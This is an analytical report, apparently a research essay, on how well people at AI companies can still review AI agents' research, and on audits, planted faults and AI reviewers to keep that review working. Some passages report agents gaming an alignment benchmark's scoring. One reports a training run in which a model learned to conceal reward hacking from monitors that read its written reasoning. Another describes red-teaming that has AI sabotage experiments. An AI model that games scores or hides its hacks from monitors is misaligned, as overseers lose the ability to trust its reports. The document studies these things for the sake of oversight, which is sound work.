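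These were also well-defined calculations, which agents are especially good at. The grader looked only at the final answer, whereas *PHYRD* is concerned with whether the argument leading to it is valid. The result shows that experts can no longer count on knowing better than the model in such work. It gives little evidence about whether a model would choose the right problem, which the agents in the Kirgis experiment struggled to do.

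Anthropic's project of April 2026, in which agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, shows how an excellent measured result can still be hard to judge. The measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (score of the strong model taught by the weak one − score of the weak model) / (score of the strong model at its best − score of the weak model)

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier research, and AI agents then worked for five more days. The researchers' performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23, and the agents' was 0.97. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, those results mean scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared forum, a server that scored their attempts, and a deliberately vague starting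 direction, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked 800 hours and the two people worked only 112, assuming eight-hour days. But each agent hour cost only $22, so a company that cares about results may not mind the extra hours.

It is harder to judge what the score of 0.97 means. The models in the experiment were tiny by commercial standards. *Anthropic's Claude AARs hit 0.97*, from gentic.news, reported that the improvement wasn't statistically significant when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production model, Claude Sonnet. An expert could have read the code, confirmed the score and understood the method without being able to predict this. Finding the limit took another experiment, which a person had to think was worth running. Judging research well may often mean choosing the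 next test, which is easier for people than following every step an agent took.

The agents also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. In its technical account, Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical where the outcome can be graded, and that the bottleneck is shifting to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting to the quirks of a particular test. That conclusion seems right, and it means that even research in Carlsmith's easier category depends on an argument that the score measures what one cares about.

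A later project went better. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described how Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of faults such as deception. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), the full report, says that the best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. The model also behaved more safely in a separate audit that used conversations unlike the benchmark questions. These checks address the weakness that the April project exposed and make the result considerably more convincing than a benchmark score alone. But the audit was automated too, and a model that does well on both the benchmarks and the audit could still deceive people in ways that neither covers. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

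### Explanations and written reasoning

When reviewers can't check a conclusion directly, they tend to look at the reasons for it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how this affects their judgement in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), a field experiment with 228 people, 72 of them experts. The participants screened 48 entries in a competition for ideas to improve health care. Some worked alone, some saw pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendations with an explanation.

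When the AI gave reasons, people followed it about 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, such as the quality of the idea. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, such as whether an entry was complete. The experts responded in much the same way as the others.

Following advice more often isn't a mistake if the advice is good, and in a contest of early ideas nobody can say for certain which verdicts were right. It is worrying where the explanations had their effect, though, because people who can't check a claim have more use for the reasons given and may treat a fluent argument as a substitute for evidence. Conceptual research consists largely of claims that people can't check. However, competition entries are very different from AI research, and researchers may be more used to scrutinizing arguments.

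An explanation helps a reviewer most if it describes how the agent actually got its result. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can read it for signs of cheating, as Epoch AI's researchers did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google had found this evidence fragile. In one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

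Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that reward hacking had fallen by more than half. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

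The run wasn't part of any production model's training. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, and that companies can keep written reasoning useful by not training against it. But a reviewer outside the training team can't tell from the reasoning alone whether it was trained against.

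People can also make an agent's work worse by changing it. In a 2026 trial at Yale, professionals' edits pulled strong AI work towards the average. Suppose an editor whose own standard is 60 out of 100 moves every draft halfway towards it. She raises a draft worth 40 to 50, but lowers one worth 80 to 70. Her edits help while most drafts are worse than what she would have written and do harm once most are better, and she may not notice when that happens. If research works the same way, experts may do better to ask for another test, or refuse a result they can't verify, than to rewrite an analysis because they would have done it differently.

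## What AI companies and their outside assessors report

The experts in these tests knew their judgement was being studied. Researchers at an AI company accept or reject agents' results every day as part of their work. Outsiders learn how carefully they do this only from what the company publishes, what its staff say and what it lets an assessor see.

### Review as a bottleneck

In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic announced an automated reviewer that it uses and sells. It wrote that its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It also wrote that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads", but this describes what customers told Anthropic about their own developers, so it isn't evidence of how Anthropic's staff review code.

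The company did report that 16% of its own pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced the tool, and 54% did afterwards. Some requests without comments may have been read carefully by a reviewer who found nothing wrong. But if most of the additional comments are useful, human reviewers had been missing a lot. Anthropic has a product to sell and doesn't define "substantive", so the increase may be overstated. A person still decides whether to approve each request, because the tool can't.

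In June 2026 Anthropic described a similar bottleneck outside engineering. Its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so people must also spend time deciding what to drop.

One of Anthropic's success stories shows how hard it can be to check work at this scale. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic explained that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. Anyone checking the fixes has the same difficulty, and at 15 minutes each, 800 of them would take five working weeks. The fall in errors is strong evidence that the fixes worked, but weaker evidence that none of them damaged anything else.

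### Who chooses the better next step

In Anthropic's study of 129 research detours, a judge preferred the next step suggested by the company's best model of April 2026 over the human's 64% of the time. Anthropic also ran the comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and reported in a footnote that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

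This tested whether the judge, itself a copy of Claude, simply favoured Claude's ideas. A strongly biased judge would have preferred them in both sets, and this one did not, which is reassuring. The 64% covers only the researcher's weak decisions, however. If every research decision resembled one set or the other, the model would do better than the researcher overall only if more than about 68% of her decisions were weak (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Good researchers presumably make fewer weak decisions than that. But Anthropic picked both sets with hindsight, and some of the strong moves may have been lucky, so neither percentage applies to an ordinary decision.

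A researcher supervising an agent doesn't know at the time whether her decision is good or bad. Anthropic could sort the decisions only because it had seen how the sessions ended. A researcher who always took the model's suggestion would improve most of her bad decisions but make most of her good ones worse, so people's judgement was still useful as of April. The models gained 13 percentage points on the bad decisions in five months, but Anthropic published no such trend for the good ones. That trend would better show when people's judgement was no longer adding much.

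### How often people step in

Anthropic reports that its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude steadily less often over the year to June, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks. It published this as a success rate, which reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model classifies a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

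OpenAI sorts its tasks by how long a person would take to do them. It found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved interventions, and that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

The company's November figures are for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Besides the rise to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, the share for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other 65% of these longer tasks include both failures and tasks that people rescued, so this isn't an intervention rate. Udinmwen's figures for different types of task have the same limitation. Agents surely need more help with complex inference coding, where they usually fail, than with checks on training runs, but the percentages don't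 show how often people helped.

In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. This is a reasonable way to get a clean measurement, but it also removes the tasks where human judgement matters most, because a result the classifier can't score is probably hard for the researcher to judge too.

Researchers at OpenAI also have a great deal to follow. The Rundown AI reported that in October their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A researcher who spent a whole workday following that activity would have between ten and eleven minutes for each hour of it. Many of those hours need no attention, but some use is far above the average. Udinmwen put the heaviest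 use at up to $23,000 of agent time a day, nearly ten times the median of $2,400.

### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

People may step in less because agents make fewer mistakes, because people notice fewer of those mistakes, or because people have learned which tasks to hand over. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so better delegation could explain part of the improvement.

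If people step in whenever they notice a fault and never otherwise, then

intervention rate = share of tasks with a fault × share of faults noticed

The table uses invented numbers. In each of the last three rows, the intervention rate has halved from 30% to 15%.

| | Tasks with a fault | Faults noticed | Tasks where people step in | Faulty share of the tasks left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 75% | 30% | 14% |
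| Better agents | 20% | 75% | 15% | 6% |
| Weaker scrutiny | 40% | 37.5% | 15% | 29% |
| Some of both | 30% | 50% | 15% | 18% |

Anthropic's success rate doesn't avoid the problem, because it defines a session's success partly by whether the session needs corrections. If engineers stopped noticing faults, they would make fewer corrections and the rate could rise. The Claude judge protects against this only to the extent that it catches faults the engineers missed.

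Agents have improved. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it has the model speed up some code that trains a small AI system, with the correctness checks fixed in advance. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and this measure doesn't depend on how carefully people review the work. Better agents must therefore explain some of the fall in corrections. But the situation in the last row of the table is still possible, where agents make a quarter fewer faults than at the start but more faults get through because people notice only half of them.

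A company could settle this by drawing 200 tasks at random from those that nobody corrected and having someone check them properly. The faulty share would be near 6%, 18% or 29%, and 200 tasks are enough to tell these apart. Counting only the faults that turn up later would take less work but would miss the rest. To learn why reviewers missed faults, the company would need to know how long they spent on each task and whether they opened the code. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would control for changes in the mix of tasks.

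Neither company has published these figures for its research. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the measures both had disclosed and found none that addressed whether staff understood the work.

OpenAI's public revision history for a set of mathematics results shows what a useful record might look like. The company released the results, which came from an internal model, on October 6. The Rundown AI found in the history that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A similar history for merged research code would be more useful than another intervention rate. However, unlike mathematics, which many outsiders check for mistakes, a company's private code gets no outside checking.

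It would also help to know which tasks people step in on. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that after about a third of their requests, they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request demanded more expertise, which is what one would hope to see from people who are paying attention. A drop in how often an AI company's researchers step in would be much less worrying if it were confined to easy tasks than if the same drop were spread across all tasks.

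### What the staff say

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee describes days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, then days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote only the second part to show that oversight is under strain. The full version is more troubling, because the employee probably understood no more on the good days and found that out only when something broke.

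Two researchers at OpenAI have described similar changes. Daniel Selsam wrote about the loss of "the ability and the will" to own the work, and said his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Another, who writes as roon, said that people have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first produced, although "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". Bodkin and colleagues quote both. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more positive. According to Hvylya, he told MIT Technology Review that nobody edits code all the time any more and that staff manage groups of agents instead. Until recently, Pachocki had refused even to use autocomplete.

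Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes where this leads in a post called "Steps of AI Adoption". He puts Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, as Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, development is automated and people manage by exception, looking only at flagged cases. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that a person approves each pull request, because someone can approve every request but read only the flagged ones. The quality of oversight then depends on whatever does the flagging.

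These quotations show that some well-placed people feel they are losing track of the work, but not how many. Anthropic took its quotations from internal discussions, with permission, for an article about how much AI speeds up its research, while Bodkin and colleagues chose theirs for a paper proposing audits of understanding. Employees who follow the work well have little reason to post about it. Still, the remarks come from two rival companies and agree on a fairly specific point, that people have stopped reading code they used to read. They are stronger evidence of that than of anyone losing the ability to judge research.

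Surveys would reach more people but have problems too. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. People who misjudge how much faster AI has made them may also be wrong about how much of their work they still understand.

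Some of what staff describe is visible in company records. One Anthropic employee wrote that asking a colleague to help with a script used to create "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. The company considers this progress, because agents solve the problems faster. But a colleague who came to fix a script also saw the experiment and might have asked why it had no control group. Nobody has measured how many mistakes such conversations caught, and the figures for code review would not have included those mistakes.

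According to The Rundown AI, some OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report faulted the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They were evidently reading at least some of what the agents wrote. In a survey of 101 people, however, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to frontier agents. A team that made this trade would have far fewer people to check a larger amount of work.

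### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a much closer view of Anthropic than most outsiders have. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted free use of AI models for the work but no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR saw both benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

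Most of the team estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

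AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it applies to clearly specified tasks, and research often isn't clearly specified. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa rightly points out that this is a different quantity from the pace of AI development. For example, someone can set up ten experiments in an afternoon and learn nothing from them.

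This evidence bears on how much there is to review, but it doesn't measure how well people review it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. If models improve twice as fast, a company that reconsiders its safeguards every six months will find as much change each time as it used to find in a year.

The assessment also shows that an outsider with access can reveal what a company's public statement leaves out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall speed-up could plausibly be more than two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have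 been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but it was more reassuring than the private one.

Readers of METR's own report have a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it removed confidential details that rival developers could use to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

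Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains models faster would help its competitors. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents giving outsiders deep access as the answer, because they can see what the company can't publish and share their reasoned conclusions. That works to the extent that people trust the assessor. METR has earned some trust by disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In May it judged that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also disclose where a redaction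 affected its findings, which is much better than Anthropic removing the material without saying so.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down. This is the most unfortunate gap for assessing human review. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, yet METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports. Both can be true, because Anthropic may be giving more of the checking to AI, its staff may be reading less of each change, or the review queue may delay ordinary code without holding up the experiments that improve the models. Readers can't tell which from the public version of the assessment.

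## Measures that could keep human review effective

Intervention rates don't show whether researchers understand the work they approve, so a company has to question them to find out. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this systematically, in a "comprehension audit" that resembles a thesis defence, and stopping the work if nobody can explain it.

### Comprehension audits

Outside auditors spend months inside the company, follow its plans, code and experiments, and choose contributions to examine. A contribution is work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or the conclusion of an experiment. It may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, however much AI did.

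The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting with too little notice for the team to cram. For up to about ninety minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display a file but not to answer questions. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time.

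The auditors apply Bodkin and colleagues' three-tier standard for meaningful approval. It requires deep understanding of the design, code and process; familiarity with the findings and analysis; and only limited understanding of the model's internals. A different person can answer questions about each area.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the company must pause the work and the release, even for internal use, of every system that depends on it until a follow-up shows that the team has caught up. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

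If auditors had picked Priya's data filter, they would probably have asked why it helped with science in particular. She knew only what was in the agent's summary. To lift the pause, someone on her team would have had to work out the answer and would quite possibly have found the leaked test questions.

Auditors can examine only a small sample. If a share f of contributions is poorly understood and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is

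P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of contributions are poorly understood, 20 audits have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits would be needed at other rates.

| Share poorly understood | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

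These figures hold only if auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognise it only half the time, the 88% falls to 64%. A clean record also gives limited reassurance, because passing 20 audits in a row would not rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, that up to about 14% of a company's work is poorly understood.

Audits are a poor way to catch individual mistakes. If a company makes 200 contributions in a quarter and 20 are poorly understood, 20 random audits will find two of them on average, and the other 18 will go ahead. Auditors can do better by also choosing contributions that look neglected, such as those where the records show nobody questioning the agent. But they need to keep choosing some at random, or they can't tell whether understanding across the company is getting better or worse.

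The audits would take a modest amount of work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits over three months would take two auditors about 1,000 hours in total and the company's staff about 150, or about seven staff hours per audit. This doesn't include the time to train the auditors and give them access. Finding qualified auditors is probably harder than paying them, since they need to know as much as the researchers they question.

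Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be lenient, so Bodkin and colleagues would ideally have someone else choose the auditors and a review board oversee them. Few suitable organisations exist, though, and those mostly rely on companies for access. To prevent an engineer from being blamed for a system that nobody could have understood, the scheme makes the whole team responsible and forbids punishing individuals. That helps, but everyone in the company would still know whose project had held up the release.

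Competition might also lead companies to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the audits would extend something the companies already accept. But neither company has promised to let evaluators test what staff understand, and a company may be willing to admit an observer who can't stop a release.

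The biggest limitation is that the audits test whether a team understands its work, not whether the work is right. The grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures, so a team could pass by giving a clear, detailed explanation of an unfair comparison between two training methods. This seems acceptable as long as nobody treats a pass as approval of the result, because people who understand an experiment are at least able to notice what is wrong with it.

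No AI company has tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were bad at spotting people who didn't. They could find out by asking a few people to defend work they had only skimmed and checking whether the auditors noticed.

### Making people accountable

Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to improve even the work that auditors never examine, because people will check more carefully if they might have to explain themselves. The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes missed events or gave misleading information. Making pilots accountable for their performance didn't significantly change it. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation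 more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have caused this, though pilots who were already careful may also have been more likely to feel accountable.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which accountability helped. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. However, in a hiring study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that the final decision was theirs made no difference. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped.

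A company probably gains little by telling reviewers that they are responsible, because they already know it. Audits are more demanding, because reviewers have to expect specific questions about a specific piece of work. The hiring result also suggests giving reviewers something to examine. An agent that reports a three-point gain could also report the score on each part of the test, so that even a reviewer less suspicious than Tom would see that only science had improved.

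### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Most airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, explain that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, and lets the airport measure how many threats they catch.

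*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that baggage screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items. This doesn't establish that they catch the same share of real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, presumably from a very different kind of test.

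Planted items can also look fake, and screeners have said that they sometimes spot one for this reason, for instance when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested 83 screeners on images from an airport and found that the effect was small. Badly aligned items were easier to catch, but they appeared in only about one image in six. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

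In code, the equivalent would be a crude bug that no agent would write. An AI company could avoid this by planting faults that its agents have made and its reviewers have missed. It would need many of them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative library of items and pooled data. Code review has a similar requirement, since measuring a catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted faults. If one change in 100 contains a planted fault, an engineer who reviews 160 changes a week will need more than a year to see that many, but 30 engineers together will see them in about two weeks. The company could therefore soon learn how well its reviewers perform as a group, but not which of them are careless.

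It is less clear that planted items make people better at finding real ones. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked for Wolfe's team, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. For now, the main reason to plant faults is to measure how well reviewers catch them, which hardly anything else does. The main drawbacks are that reviewers spend time on planted faults and that one could get merged, so software would have to remove each fault as soon as someone approves it.

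Chan and colleagues suggest a tougher version, which they call oversight red-teaming. In a copy of its research environment, the company instructs an AI system to sabotage an experiment, insert a hidden weakness or manipulate a result, then counts how often its safeguards catch the attempt. This tests whether the safeguards can detect deliberate concealment, which doesn't resemble ordinary bugs. It can't show how often agents would try such things without instructions, and a model may behave differently in an artificial environment.

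### Practice without agents

If planted faults showed that reviewers were getting worse, practice would be an obvious remedy. In 2013 the FAA advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The advice was sensible, but the pilots in Casner's study could still fly well by hand. They were weaker at diagnosing faults, and those who had trained for it did no better, perhaps because the training included few surprises.

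Practice therefore has to exercise the skill that is fading and include surprises. A researcher who spends a day writing code by hand will mainly maintain her coding skills. She would probably gain more from spending an afternoon checking, without agents, whether a suspicious result is real. The planted faults could supply such results, and she wouldn't know in advance whether there was anything to find.

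If a researcher gets four times as much done with AI as without it, which was the median estimate in Anthropic's March poll, working without it one day in ten would reduce her output by 7.5%. That loss seems worth accepting to keep reviewers who can tell when an agent is wrong, but a company racing its competitors may disagree. The company would also have to enforce the rule, which Shen and Tamkin found hard even in an experiment. Nobody has tested whether one day in ten is enough to preserve research judgement, or whether researchers need it at all if they keep questioning their agents closely.

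### AI reviewers

Practice keeps people able to find faults but doesn't give them more time to look. AI reviewers can read everything. Anthropic's reviewer takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 per pull request. Anthropic reports that it finds something in 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Engineers may not mark every wrong finding, but even several times that rate would be low. In contrast, the checker that Luo and colleagues tested on research projects wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, perhaps because a bug is easier to confirm than a flaw in an experiment.

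Anthropic's test on old code is still the best evidence that such a reviewer adds something to human review. In that test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. But all of those bugs eventually broke something, which many faults in research never do. Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes by the engineers who wrote the code, so the result doesn't measure how well Claude finds its own mistakes.

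Finding the mistakes that remain after an agent has checked its own work could be much harder than finding mistakes in a test. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, then recognises and fixes 80 of them before submitting. A second copy of the same model might find 80% of the mistakes in a test containing all 100, but as a reviewer it has to find the 20 that are left. If its blind spots were unrelated to the first copy's, it would find 16 of them. If half of the 20 were in a blind spot that both copies share, it would find eight of the other ten. If all 20 were, it would find none.

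An AI reviewer probably misses some, but not all, of the faults that the AI author missed. Even a fresh copy of the same model can catch some of them when it is only looking for faults, much as people find errors in their own essays a week later. A company can reduce the overlap by using another developer's model, though it may not want a rival's system reading its code. It can also give the reviewer something the author didn't have, such as a hidden set of test questions. It should score the reviewer on faults in work that agents actually submitted, since those are the kind the reviewer will face.

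An AI reviewer may also make people less careful. Suppose an engineer catches 60% of faults on her own, so 40% escape. An AI reviewer that catches a third of what she misses reduces this to 27%. But if she relies on the AI and her own catch rate drops to 40%, she misses 60%, the AI catches a third of those, and 40% escape again. The AI would probably catch more than a third in practice, because the faults she stopped catching might be easy ones. In a study of knee scans that BrainFacts describes, AI help raised clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, although the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. A reviewer could get more of the benefit by writing down her own concerns before she reads the AI's comments, though this would take some time.

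As people leave more of the bugs to AI, their job is to decide whether the experiment answers the question, whether the comparison is fair, and which of the reviewer's 7.5 findings matter. The agents in the Kirgis experiment were weakest at this, treating fatal problems and small ones alike. Some researchers want to automate AI research without human inspection, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that even these researchers admit nobody yet knows how to do this safely. They argue that people should have to understand the work until someone has made a strong case that AI review is enough. That seems right for anything that ends up in a trained model, though AI review is probably already good enough for a tool that draws charts.

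### Who reviews, and what they review

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approve more and comment less as they gain experience with agents. They suggest limiting how many of the agents' changes any one person reviews, having someone recheck the work when a reviewer approves many in a row, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the faults that turned up later. They haven't tested any of these ideas.

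Checking long runs of approvals will become less useful as agents improve, because it will increasingly flag reviewers who are doing their job well. At the end of Yu's study, reviewers approved 42% of changes. At that rate, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 6,000 sets of ten, so such a run would deserve a second look. But if 98% of changes are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve all of any given 50 changes more than a third of the time. Rechecking a few randomly chosen approvals from every reviewer would work better.

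Rotating reviewers has a precedent in airport security. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study that found that performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. Code reviewers can take a break whenever they like, so they have less need for a time limit. Rotating them between projects might keep them from getting too used to one agent, but newcomers don't know what the agents have already tried, which is a serious drawback. It might be better to keep one reviewer on each project and change a second every few months.

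Sending people fewer decisions seems more promising, and under Turan's fatigue model it could make review safer as well as cheaper. The difficulty is choosing which decisions to send, and the size of a change is a bad guide. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. Its AI reviewer caught the problem, which the engineer later said they would have missed. A company should choose based on how much harm a fault could do and whether anyone could undo it. A change to the data for a large training run would then go to a person even if it was one line long. People should still review a random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody will find out when the sorting is wrong.

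Rejecting an AI's work also has to be easy. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI's error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag it. Many companies require reviewers to explain a rejection, while an approval takes one click. Requiring a sentence of explanation for important approvals too would reduce the temptation to approve. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, which is a reason to keep a few sceptics on the team.

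### Counting the faults found later

To learn whether any of these measures works, a company needs to know which faults got through. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives," in which the company randomly samples its agents' output, including code, analyses of experiments and records of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, it notes whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped, what faults turned up, how serious they were, and when someone found them. It can then compare the faults in work that people reviewed closely with those in work they barely looked at.

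Of the 14 metrics they recommend for tracking oversight, this is probably the most useful for judging human review, and they expect it to take the most effort. People and AI often each do part of the work, so the company has to label who did what. Experts may disagree about whether an analysis is faulty, and a fault in a research result may go unnoticed for years. Companies may also be reluctant to publish numbers that make their oversight look bad.

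Comparing fault rates in closely reviewed and quickly approved changes can mislead, because people review the riskiest work most closely. Suppose 3% of closely reviewed changes and 1% of quickly approved ones turn out to have serious faults. Close review may still have been very effective if the changes that received it were much more dangerous to begin with. A company could solve this problem by deciding at random how closely people review its ordinary changes. If 1,000 changes reviewed for three minutes each turned out to contain 20 serious faults, and another 1,000 reviewed for 24 minutes each contained eight, the extra 350 hours of review prevented 12 faults, or one for every 29 hours. Managers could then decide whether preventing a serious fault is worth 29 hours of an engineer's time.

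Some other metrics would give earlier warning. Software could track how much of their time researchers spend reviewing agents' work, though this would raise privacy concerns and miss thinking done away from a screen. A company could list the actions its agents may take without approval and track how the list grows. It could also ask people who sign off on a training run how much AI contributed to the decision and who checked that contribution. Chan and colleagues advise reading such figures together, since a rise in faults is more worrying if AI is also shaping more of the big decisions.

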